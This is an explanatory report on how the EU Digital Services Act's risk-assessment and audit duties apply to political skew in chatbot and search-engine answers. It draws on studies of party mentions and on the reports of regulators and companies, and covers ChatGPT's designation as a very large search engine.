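# Political skew in chatbot answers and the EU Digital Services Act

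## What the law asks of large services, and how a chatbot produces an answer

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries, which are companies that transmit, store or help people find information supplied by others. Its heaviest duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The EU adopted the regulation in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of its provisions are written for services that rank or display other people's content, whereas ChatGPT composes its own text. The Commission nevertheless designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The duties apply from January 2027 and include assessing risks to elections and media pluralism. Whether a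 chatbot that leans towards certain parties or positions creates such a risk depends on what the regulation requires and on how the chatbot produces its text.

The difference between ranking and composing shows up in a simple question about an election. Before the European Parliament election of 2024, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, ran 25 automated browsers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal and entered queries that named no party and revealed no preference. Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo each returned a first page of eight results. Most results led to general election sites such as the EU's own europa.eu. The query "European parliament parties" sometimes also brought up a reference page on a particular group, for instance the Wikipedia entry for the far-right Identity and Democracy, or a page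 on the liberal ALDE or the centre-right EPP, but never one on a left-leaning group. The researchers put similar questions to two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which at that time and in that version could not. "What are the best European Parliament parties?" produced prose that named parties and individual politicians. (The word "best" invites a judgement that the search query does not, so the two are close relatives and not the same question.)

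Damião and colleagues counted political names in the addresses and headlines of 11,640 search results and in the full text of 128 chatbot answers. All four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties and politicians more often than those of any other party family. Whether that is skew depends on the expected distribution, which could be equal shares for all, shares of seats, or shares of press coverage. Compared with polls, past results and media coverage, the search engines still overrepresented the far right in Europe. The chatbots were more balanced, but mentioned far-right and Green names somewhat too often.

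### The duties in Articles 34 to 40

Article 34(1) of the DSA obliges the provider of a designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the service's design or functioning, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. The provider must do this by the date on which the duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Commentators number the risk groups in different ways, so it is safer to keep the article's own letters:

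- (a) "the dissemination of illegal content through their services";
- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, among them "freedom of expression and information, including the freedom and pluralism of the media";
- (c) negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security";
- (d) negative effects connected with gender-based violence, the health of the public or the protection of minors, and serious harm to a person's "physical and mental well-being".

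A political lean in answers about an election could fall under (b), for its effect on pluralism, and under (c), for its effect on electoral processes. Both points cover "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot wait for proof of harm before investigating. Under Recital 84, in the explanatory preamble, providers should also consider lawful information that contributes to the risks.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe that the DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. They report earlier scholars' criticism that it leaves open which system a provider has to assess: the whole service, one algorithm inside it, or the wider environment. They propose four marks of a systemic risk: the scale of the harm, a collective harm larger than the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and effects that cascade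 in ways nobody can fully predict. A political lean in a chatbot with tens of millions of European users would easily meet the test of scale. Collective harm is harder to establish because it requires an account of how public debate is affected when many people receive answers with the same lean.

Article 34(2) requires the provider to examine its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", its content moderation, its terms and conditions and their enforcement, its selection of advertisements, and its data practices. The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation, and regional and linguistic differences. Linguistic differences have some relevance to chatbots, because Damião and colleagues found ideological patterns that varied with the language of the prompt.

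Some of these terms fit a chatbot badly. Article 3 of the DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritise information, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The same article defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own model. For risk assessment, the phrase "any other relevant algorithmic system" covers most of what these definitions leave out, since a language model is plainly a relevant algorithmic system.

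Article 35 requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified, with particular regard to how those measures affect fundamental rights. Possible measures include redesigning the service and testing and adapting its algorithms. Another is labelling deceptive generated images, audio and video, but this item does not cover text. The provider chooses among the measures, but under recital 86 it should give particular consideration to freedom of expression, so it would need a separate justification for suppressing lawful political answers.

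Under Article 37, the provider pays for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Their opinion on whether it has complied with its duties is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A provider could in principle pass if it had carefully assessed a political lean in its chatbot's answers and taken sensible steps to reduce it, even if some of the lean remained.

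Article 38 requires platforms and search engines that use recommender systems to offer at least one version of each system that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be answers generated without stored memories or inferred traits. How far the article applies to chatbots is uncertain, because it covers search engines but the definition of a recommender system mentions only platforms.

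Article 40 gives the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the responsible national regulator, access to the data they need to check compliance. It also requires providers to explain on request how their algorithms work and how they test them. Researchers vetted by the Coordinator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks. Article 40(12) gives researchers easier access to data that is already "publicly accessible" in the service's interface. This suits search results, which anyone can see by typing the query. A user's conversation with a chatbot is not public, so researchers who want to know what answers people actually received will probably need to be vetted.

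### What media pluralism covers

The DSA takes the phrase "freedom and pluralism of the media" from Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and does not define it. The phrase can refer to at least four things: the number of independent owners who control the media, the number of separate news sources, the range of viewpoints those sources offer, and the range people actually encounter. A later EU regulation, the *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), emphasizes content. Its Article 3 concerns the audience's right of access to "a plurality of editorially independent media content".

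Generated answers affect the diversity of sources, at least when the chatbot searches the web, because the system uses some pages and leaves out the rest. Their effect on newspapers as businesses is less direct. They do not change who owns a newspaper, though over the years they may affect how much it earns.

A chatbot's answer most immediately affects which viewpoints people encounter. A search page with ten links offers a range of viewpoints, and the reader chooses which links to open, so she and the search engine share the selection. A composed answer leaves much less of the selection to the reader. She encounters the viewpoints it includes and no others, unless she asks again or opens the cited pages. The range offered across the whole service is spread over millions of private answers, which only the provider can compare.

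### Where slant can enter an answer

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, define communication bias as the "expression, amplification, and systematic favoring" of particular social, cultural or political outlooks in what language models write, which can affect users' beliefs and eventually public debate. They distinguish it from data bias, a skew in the training material that may cause it, and from automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without much scrutiny, which may worsen it. An answer can show communication bias without any false statements, through the facts it includes and leaves out. In their view, EU rules tend to reach such bias only as a by-product of provisions against illegal content. That seems right for much of the DSA, but less so for Article 34(1)(b) and (c), which also apply to lawful content.

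The definition concerns a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can apply it even though they cannot see the training files. Article 34 requires a provider to go beyond the answers and identify which parts of its own design contribute to the risk.

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text in its **training data**, an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Opinions that are common in the collection, or in the part the developer chose to keep, become more likely in the output. Kuenzler and Schmid add that interested groups may try to influence the training data, and that new models increasingly train on text generated by older ones. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that training compresses the collection into numerical parameters, after which nobody can attribute the model's knowledge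 to specific sources.

A search engine keeps an index instead. Google's holds about 400 billion documents, according to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. Each document has an address, so an auditor with access could draw a sample and count how many come from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A chatbot's developer can count the documents in a training collection too, but would learn little about the chatbot's answers, because there is no fixed ratio between the share of documents that favour a party and the share of answers that do.

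**Later training on feedback** comes next. People, or another model that applies written guidelines, score or compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that score well. If the raters tend to prefer one side's framing of a dispute, or the guidelines treat one position as harmful, the model's answers will show the same preference. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that extra training meant to limit certain kinds of content can inadvertently introduce more bias. Training can also teach a model to refuse. Damião and colleagues excluded refusals before counting political names, which is reasonable for their purpose, but such a count will miss the slant of a model that declines to discuss one party more readily than another.

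Search companies also use human ratings, but those ratings affect the order of pages that already exist. A page that falls from third place to thirtieth is still on the list, where a researcher can find it. For example, the 2025 study *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* collected Google's top 100 results for each query to see how far the sources of generated answers overlapped with Google's results at different ranks. There is no such list of the sentences a model might have produced but did not.

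The provider's standing instructions, known as the **system prompt**, are placed ahead of the conversation, and users normally do not see them. They might direct the model to present several sides of a contested question, to avoid recommending a party, or to treat certain outlets as unreliable. A few such sentences can change political answers across a whole service without any retraining, and the company can remove them as quickly as it added them. Kuenzler and Schmid count purposeful decisions by AI companies among the causes of slant, and the system prompt is probably the easiest way to carry one out. The counterpart in ranking is a manual rule that demotes a class of websites. Anyone who saved the results before and after such a rule can see which sites moved. After a change to a chatbot's instructions, an outsider can compare only the old and new answers, and must first decide which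 differences in wording are differences in viewpoint.

**Web retrieval** is the stage that most resembles ordinary search. ChatGPT's software determines automatically whether a question calls for a web search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46 percent of queries for which it does. The system then obtains pages, adds their text to the question, and composes an answer from the whole. Since the pages exist beforehand and the answer usually cites some of them, researchers can count them. Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, did so for four web-connected systems in the week before Japan's general election of February 2026 and set the figures beside Google results from the 2024 US presidential campaign:

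| Type of source | Four chatbot systems, Japan 2026 | Google results, US 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates', parties' and other self-published sites | 24.8–44.3% | 5.1% |
| Open platforms such as Reddit | up to 22.2% | 4.5% |
| Government agencies and other independent institutions | 1.4–3.0% | 39.3% |

The press supplied most of the rest. These differences are large, but the two collections come from different countries and years. Every Japanese question was also about which party to vote for, which would push any search towards party websites. Zhang and Xiao therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

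The pages available to chatbots can also be skewed. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* notes that reputable publishers often block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and that this lowers the quality of generated search results. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a related problem with a test on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, which needed a balanced pool of ten search results per question. The pools were drawn mainly from articles that AI systems had cited in real answers, but for three of the questions those articles included too few right-leaning ones, and more had to be found elsewhere. Five questions are too few to support a general claim, and the shortage may result as much from what publishers make available as from what the systems select.

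Even a complete count of sources cannot show whether an answer is slanted. In Zhang and Xiao's US collection, 92 percent of the pages mentioned both major parties, so the model could draw material on either party from nearly any page. They also kept the pool of pages constant and rewrote a single page to promote a named candidate or party. That candidate or party often gained exposure in the generated answer, most clearly when the rewrite improved the page's organisation or argued for a position against its rivals. In a ranked list, such an edit could at most move one link up or down.

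Chatbots may also draw on **user memory**, notes from earlier conversations that the system adds to the model's prompt. Zhang and Xiao tested the effect of such information by placing a voter profile in the prompt. When the profile stated a party identity, it produced gaps of up to 11.6 percentage points in a party's exposure, more than the gain from rewriting one web page. When the profile only hinted at the voter's party, the shift varied by model. Their measure counts friendly and hostile mentions alike, so it does not establish that the answers flattered the voter.

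Search engines also personalise, by reordering or replacing links. In the US part of their study, Damião and colleagues found no notable difference between Republican and Democratic areas in how often search results mentioned each party. But location is a much weaker signal of a user's politics than a declared party, and the browsers in that study had no history of political conversation.

The remaining source of variation is **random sampling**. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software draws one of them, which need not be the likeliest. The same person can therefore ask the same question twice and get answers that name different parties. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* set the "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness, to zero. This makes systems easier to compare, but it also makes the answers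 less like those ordinary users get. Random sampling need not favour any party over many answers, but it makes a single answer weak evidence of slant, so a tester has to repeat each question many times to estimate how often the chatbot names each party.

Ranked search results also change over time. Zhang and Xiao compared Google results on seven days spread over 106 days of the US campaign. For queries about the nominees, a quarter of all the addresses they saw appeared on all seven days; for queries about recent stories, none did. Still, a saved results page contains everything the engine displayed there for that query at that place and time, and its contents can be counted. A hundred saved chatbot answers are a sample from a far larger set of possible answers, most of which no user will ever see.

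### Two meanings of "gatekeeper"

Kuenzler and Schmid describe AI systems as gatekeepers of information and think that language models could supplant the existing ones. They use the word in its ordinary sense, to mean anyone who controls which information reaches the public, such as an editor who chooses what goes on a front page. Search engines are gatekeepers because they determine which pages a reader sees first. A chatbot controls more, because it also determines which statements from a page to repeat and how to word them.

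"Gatekeeper" also has a technical meaning in EU law. Under the Digital Markets Act, a separate regulation on competition, a gatekeeper is a company the Commission has designated as one because of its entrenched market power. Designation under the DSA depends on the type of service and its number of users, and does not make a company a gatekeeper. The provider of a chatbot that controls much of what people learn about an election may therefore not be a gatekeeper in the legal sense. A company can also hold that status because of an app store that has little to do with political information.

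## TikTok, Google Search and Bing: risk assessment and audit of ranking systems

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. The case is about mental health, not party politics, but it shows in detail how the Commission examines a system that selects lawful content. Google Search and Bing are closer to ChatGPT in function than TikTok is. Their owners have written yearly risk assessments since 2023, and outside auditors have checked their compliance since 2024.

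### TikTok's "For You" feed

TikTok's main screen, the "For You" feed, is an endless stream of short videos chosen for each user by a recommender system. The press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more similar content the algorithm recommends. Watching and liking a video both count as interaction. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a news report with long extracts from the Commission's full text, gives the example of a user who keeps watching videos about weight loss or body image. The system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and supplies more. A user who keeps watching because the videos upset her therefore sends the system much the same signal as someone who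 enjoys them.

The Commission alleges that the harm comes from repetition. According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials said they had deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One such video may be harmless, but an official said that a chain of hundreds or thousands harms people's mental well-being. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, which means outsiders cannot yet judge how good the tests were.

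The Commission considers that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly and failed to reduce it. It accepts that TikTok had identified some of the problems but says the company did not analyse them properly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) looks for gaps in TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. But it placed them in a wider category, "Online Engagement Risks", together with extended use and social comparison, and gave the whole category one set of ratings: "Medium-High" for severity, "Likely" for probability, "Medium-High" for inherent risk (before safeguards) and "Medium" for residual risk (after safeguards).

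Readers cannot infer from those four ratings how likely the feed would be to lead a user from one sad video to fifty, or whether TikTok thought this more likely for a 14-year-old than for an adult. Isola also found little information on how often similar videos followed a first viewing, or whether they became more extreme.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to break up runs of similar videos on themes that are acceptable in one video but may cause problems in many. The Commission judged it ineffective. Its officials said that refreshing the feed helped only for a short time and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. According to the Commission, the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something.

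TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the dispersion software tolerates, and Isola objects to the evidence the company gives for its "Medium" rating. Part of that evidence is a count of videos removed for breaking the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion operates on videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so the count does not show whether dispersion works. Martin recounts a Bloomberg story about an internal review, according to which TikTok kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group that did not receive design changes meant to limit repeated exposure. If so, TikTok should have had better evidence available, because it could compare what the two groups saw.

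The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, to stop using viewing time as a signal, to make the controls easier to find, and to test the algorithm regularly. It is not asking TikTok to remove any videos.

TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). A spokesperson also said that the Commission had misrepresented the platform's architecture, and that users already have direct control over what they see. The findings are preliminary, so the Commission has not yet decided whether TikTok broke the law. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators sit. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and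 fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A feed or search engine that leaned towards one party could raise a similar problem, since every item might be lawful and any effect would come from seeing many of them. The case would be harder to make, because no profession can settle how many articles about each party a voter ought to see. With weight-loss videos, the Commission could ask psychologists what long runs of them do to a vulnerable teenager, and showing fewer in a row is plainly an improvement.

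The Commission also has an election case open against TikTok. It opened the case in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists election-related risks among the investigations still running in early 2026. The case covers political advertising and coordinated manipulation of the recommender system, but not whether the feed gives a fair range of views in the absence of manipulation.

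### What a DSA auditor tests

The Commission investigates a few companies at a time, whereas the yearly audit covers every designated service. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, a private firm, and Article 37(3) tries to limit the conflict of interest. The firm may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the twelve months after it. It may not audit the same provider under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of objectivity. The audit reports include documents attesting that the auditor meets these conditions. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its app store, Google Play, has them for Ernst & Young (EY) in an appendix.

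Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which the Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out the method. Much of its vocabulary comes from financial auditing:

- *Reasonable assurance* is the confidence the auditor needs before it reaches a conclusion: high, but short of certainty.
- *Audit criteria* are the conditions against which the auditor judges whether the provider has met a particular duty.
- The *materiality threshold* is the point beyond which an error or failure is large enough to affect the conclusion.

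The auditor gathers evidence by examining the provider's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure it does what it should. The auditor also analyses records and runs tests, which may include measurements and experiments on algorithms.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the company's reply to its second audit, shows how EY assessed compliance with Article 14(6). That article requires a designated service to publish its terms and conditions in the official languages of all the member states where it operates. Under EY's threshold, a service would fail if its control worked properly for less than 95 percent of the audit year, if the actual or projected error was above 5 percent, or if there was some other material qualitative departure. YouTube failed because 24 of its 33 sets of terms were missing in at least two languages.

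An auditor can count translations, but a duty to assess risks to media pluralism "diligently" has no natural error rate. An auditor who applied the same threshold to that duty would have to rely on the threshold's qualitative part. The 5 percent figure is a tolerance for failures of compliance and does not limit how far search results may lean towards a party.

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. "Positive with comments" means that the provider complied but that the auditor recommends an improvement. A single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion on the service negative. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the first two years of audits across the designated services, and Google's figures can be set beside its totals:

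| Conclusion | Services compared by KPMG, year one | Services compared by KPMG, year two | Google's five services, year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% | 87% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | 7% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | 6% |

Google's column covers 352 conclusions for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, of which 305 were positive, 26 positive with comments and 21 negative. Google says it complied with 94 percent of its audited obligations, and objects that the rule on overall opinions still gives all five services a "negative". The arithmetic supports this objection. Each service had about 70 audited obligations. If each obligation had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, a service would have about a 1.3 percent chance (0.94 to the power of 70) of avoiding one. An overall "negative" is therefore almost inevitable, and readers can learn almost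 nothing from it about any particular obligation.

The 94 percent is no more informative, because it gives the same weight to a missing summary of Google Shopping's product-ratings policy, which led to a negative conclusion, as to the duty to assess every systemic risk to fundamental rights and elections. Google also points out that it had fixed 18 of the 21 failures by the time it replied, 11 of them during the audit year.

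An auditor who gives a negative opinion attaches recommendations and a timetable. EY, for example, recommended that Google Maps and YouTube supply the missing translations by 28 February 2026. The provider has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an audit implementation report, in which it explains how it will follow them or justifies a different approach. The Commission receives the documents and can use them in an investigation. A negative opinion does not in itself lead to a fine, and only the Commission can find that a provider has breached its systemic-risk duties.

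The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes in a case about X that providers must publish their risk and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit report. EY completed its reports on Google on 27 August 2025, which put the deadline in late November. Because the deadline depends on the audit, a risk assessment can stay private for much longer than three months. Google published its 2025 assessment that December and said it was doing so voluntarily and earlier than the law required.

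Companies may also black out confidential passages, which led to the dispute about X. The Commission received X's first risk report in September 2023 and refused to disclose it, including the parts that X had removed from its public version. On 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed a finding of maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. She objected that the Commission had relied on a general presumption against disclosure and had never examined which parts of the report it could release. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms and policies, points out that platforms host the published reports on their own websites and that there is no mechanism for checking whether a company has since altered one.

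No article of the DSA sets what share of the results a party, newspaper or opinion should have. The auditor tests whether the provider met its duties, so a search company could pass with some political lean left in its results if it had diligently assessed and reduced that lean. A company that had never examined its results ought to receive a negative conclusion, even if they were perfectly balanced.

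The provider also helps set the standard it is audited against. In its replies to EY, Google promises to meet "Google's benchmark" for what a summary of its terms should include, meaning the company's own standard for having met that duty. A company that wanted to measure the range of viewpoints in its results would also have to propose a benchmark.

Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued in its latest risk assessment that site-wide age checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). The auditor could compare Pornhub with the detailed guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission had issued in July 2025. In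 its 2024 guidelines on elections, the Commission asks providers to consider media diversity when they design recommender systems, but it does not specify how much diversity is enough. That would make it much harder for an auditor to fail a search engine on that ground.

### What Google and Microsoft report about their search engines

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. The company wrote 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm, and sorted them under headings such as "Freedom of Expression and Media Pluralism" and "Civic Discourse". For each statement, it looked for factors that might cause the harm, then used estimates of severity and probability to determine the inherent risk. Next, it reviewed its existing safeguards and estimated the residual risk. Finally, it compiled the most relevant safeguards and reported the results.

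Google says the inherent risk is hypothetical because it launches its services with safeguards already in place. The residual rating therefore depends heavily on how well Google thinks those safeguards work. Google concluded that, overall, the safeguards address the highest inherent risks and suit the purposes of the services.

The Search chapter covers media pluralism and civic discourse together and has a separate passage on "Promoting Accurate Information About Elections". Google says its election work consists of bringing up high-quality information, protecting its platforms from abuse, giving campaigns security tools and training, and helping people deal with AI-generated content. These are sensible measures against falsehood and interference, but Google could take them all and still show results that draw on a narrow band of political opinion, because accurate and reliable pages can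 share a point of view.

In its general findings, Google similarly treats generative AI largely as an external change. It says that widely available tools make it easier to produce large volumes of content, which affects the risk of fraud, misleading information and child sexual abuse material. But Google also publishes AI-generated text itself, in the AI Overviews that it places above the search results. The Search chapter presents their introduction among the highlights of 2025. Google's model generates the wording of these summaries, so a risk assessment that looks mainly at what other people do with AI would overlook the part for which Google is most directly responsible.

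The newest round of reports covers the companies' own systems somewhat more than earlier rounds did. Scott and Jahangir searched the filings available by 1 December 2026 and concluded that generative AI, which most companies had rated as an emerging threat a year earlier, now appears throughout their assessments of all kinds of harm. Google added risks from people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. These risks come from a chatbot's own answers, but they concern mental health. X acknowledged that AI features make intimate fakes cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok. Scott and Jahangir traced four topics across the filings of 12 services: the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. They chose the topics themselves,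 and their tool matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different ones. Still, child safety dominated the year, and their list included neither elections nor media pluralism.

EY's overall opinion on Google Search for the year to May 2025 was negative, as it was for Google's four other designated services. In its reply, Google also addresses EY's recommendations under Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), which cover assessing and reducing systemic risks, so at least one Google service received less than a plain "positive" on each of these provisions. These recommendations could concern the quality of the assessment or only how it was documented, and Google stresses that negative conclusions often concern documentation.

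Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has included a chatbot since early 2023, first as Bing Chat and later as Copilot, so its risk assessments are the nearest precedent for a service like ChatGPT. Microsoft states that in the second and third years of those assessments it rated the remaining risks to civic discourse, elections, public health and public security as "Low". The Rapid Response System lets fact-checkers and civil-society groups alert platforms to urgent problems during an election. Microsoft says Bing received no notifications through the system in any election for which it was active in the reporting period.

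That lack of reports is weak evidence about political slant. The channel exists for identifiable incidents, such as a false claim about polling stations. A tendency to mention one party more often than another is visible only across many results, so nobody looking at a single page would report it. Damião and colleagues needed thousands of search results to establish that Bing and its rivals favoured the radical right in their mentions. Microsoft's "Low" rating is a judgement about the harm that remains after safeguards, and it could be justified whether or not that count was right.

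Microsoft's published principles for Bing mention media pluralism, and the company says they also guide Bing's generative features. Under these principles, Microsoft commits to explaining its actions and may add warnings or public service announcements where results may be harmful or misleading. On a page of links, a warning appears beside text someone else wrote, but Copilot's answer is Microsoft's own product, so the more natural remedy would be to write a different answer.

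In March 2024, the Commission asked Microsoft for information about Copilot and its risks to voters. That May, it sent a legally binding request for internal documents and data that Microsoft had not supplied. According to EUbusiness, the Commission suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA through risks linked to generative AI, namely "hallucinations" (false statements that a model produces with apparent confidence), the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation of the service that can mislead voters. All three are forms of deception, so an accurate but one-sided answer would fall outside the list. The request shows that the Commission was already applying the risk-assessment duties to a chatbot inside a designated search engine, more than two years before it designated ChatGPT.

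### Criticism of the reports, and the replies

Campaigners and researchers have harshly criticised the risk reports. In *Reality check and a special present* (2025), Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, called the first reports "of no real use" and said it was still unclear how the DSA distinguishes systemic risks from others. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the reports in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

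In *From First to Second Iteration*, which focuses on elections, the civil-liberties network Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) compared the November 2025 reports with the previous set. Among other things, they examined whether the companies had dealt with risks from the design of their own services and how broadly the companies understood civic discourse. They found no substantive change for either platforms or search engines.

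Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. *Measuring Risk II*, from KGI, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, compares what Snap and YouTube disclose under the DSA with documents from US lawsuits, including the companies' own research and risk evaluations. It explores a gap between the two, mostly on risks to minors. A company has reason to write cautiously about its failings in a document that regulators and opposing lawyers will read, and this would apply equally to internal tests of political slant.

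The companies can answer that nobody told them what to write. Google says that it developed its method "absent regulatory guidance", by combining the text of the DSA with established ways of assessing business and human-rights risks. That is a fair point, since the law never defines its central term, as Hacker and colleagues observe. Google's interpretation of "systemic" is less convincing. It believes that the word rightly conveys a need for collaboration across sectors and platforms, and in its report for the second half of 2025 under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, it writes that no single actor can fully solve such problems. Both statements may be true, but Article 34 requires each provider to assess the risks that stem from its own service, and a company can change a ranking formula that favours certain outlets without help from others.

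Regulators have responded partly with more reports. Article 35(2) requires the Board of national regulators, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and good ways to reduce them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* presents the first overview as a "reference point" that draws on the platforms' documents, independent research and contributions from civil society. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports that the Commission considered the risks very large but the platforms' management of them generally effective.

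An academic critique, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), disputes the basis of that first overview. Readers cannot match claims to sources, so they cannot tell independent research from a company's description of itself. The Board also considered only risks that had already materialised, although the DSA covers foreseeable ones as well. This is a serious restriction for political slant because it excludes cases in which a lean can be measured but its effect on voters is still unknown. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) issued its second overview on 1 July 2026 and gave prominence to the protection of minors. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, described the new document as structured and evidence-based in *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

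Enforcement decisions have helped clarify what a risk assessment must contain. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) reviews two of them. In a preliminary finding about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, the Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many such children use its services. The Commission also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that it had relied on general information about online commerce instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products.

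The Meta finding, unlike the Temu decision, is not final. Both concern matters far from politics, but their reasoning is general. A search company that applied it to media pluralism could not rely on the observation that search engines usually widen people's access to news. It would need figures on its own results, and it would have to address outside studies such as the one by Damião and colleagues, even if only to explain why it thought them mistaken.

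## ChatGPT: a chatbot designated as a search engine

Microsoft's Copilot came under the DSA as part of Bing, which the Commission had already designated. ChatGPT wasn't part of a designated service, so the Commission had to decide what kind of service it was. That took ten months. The press release announcing the decision explains it in two sentences, which don't make clear whether OpenAI must examine all of ChatGPT's answers about politics or only those for which it searched the web.

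### From user figures to designation

Platforms and search engines have to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page in the company's help centre, gives a figure for "ChatGPT search", meaning its online search features, and none for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI launched the feature in October 2024. Search Engine Land reports that it had 11.2 million EU users in the first period for which the company gave a number, and growth after that was fast:

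| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly users. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the Commission replied that it was "assessing" the information, and that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service that was already designated. This did not cover ChatGPT, which is a standalone service. The Commission was still examining the matter in April 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026), and GDN Online quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis". At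 the end of that month, OpenAI published its next figure, about 159 million. Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, expected it to renew the debate.

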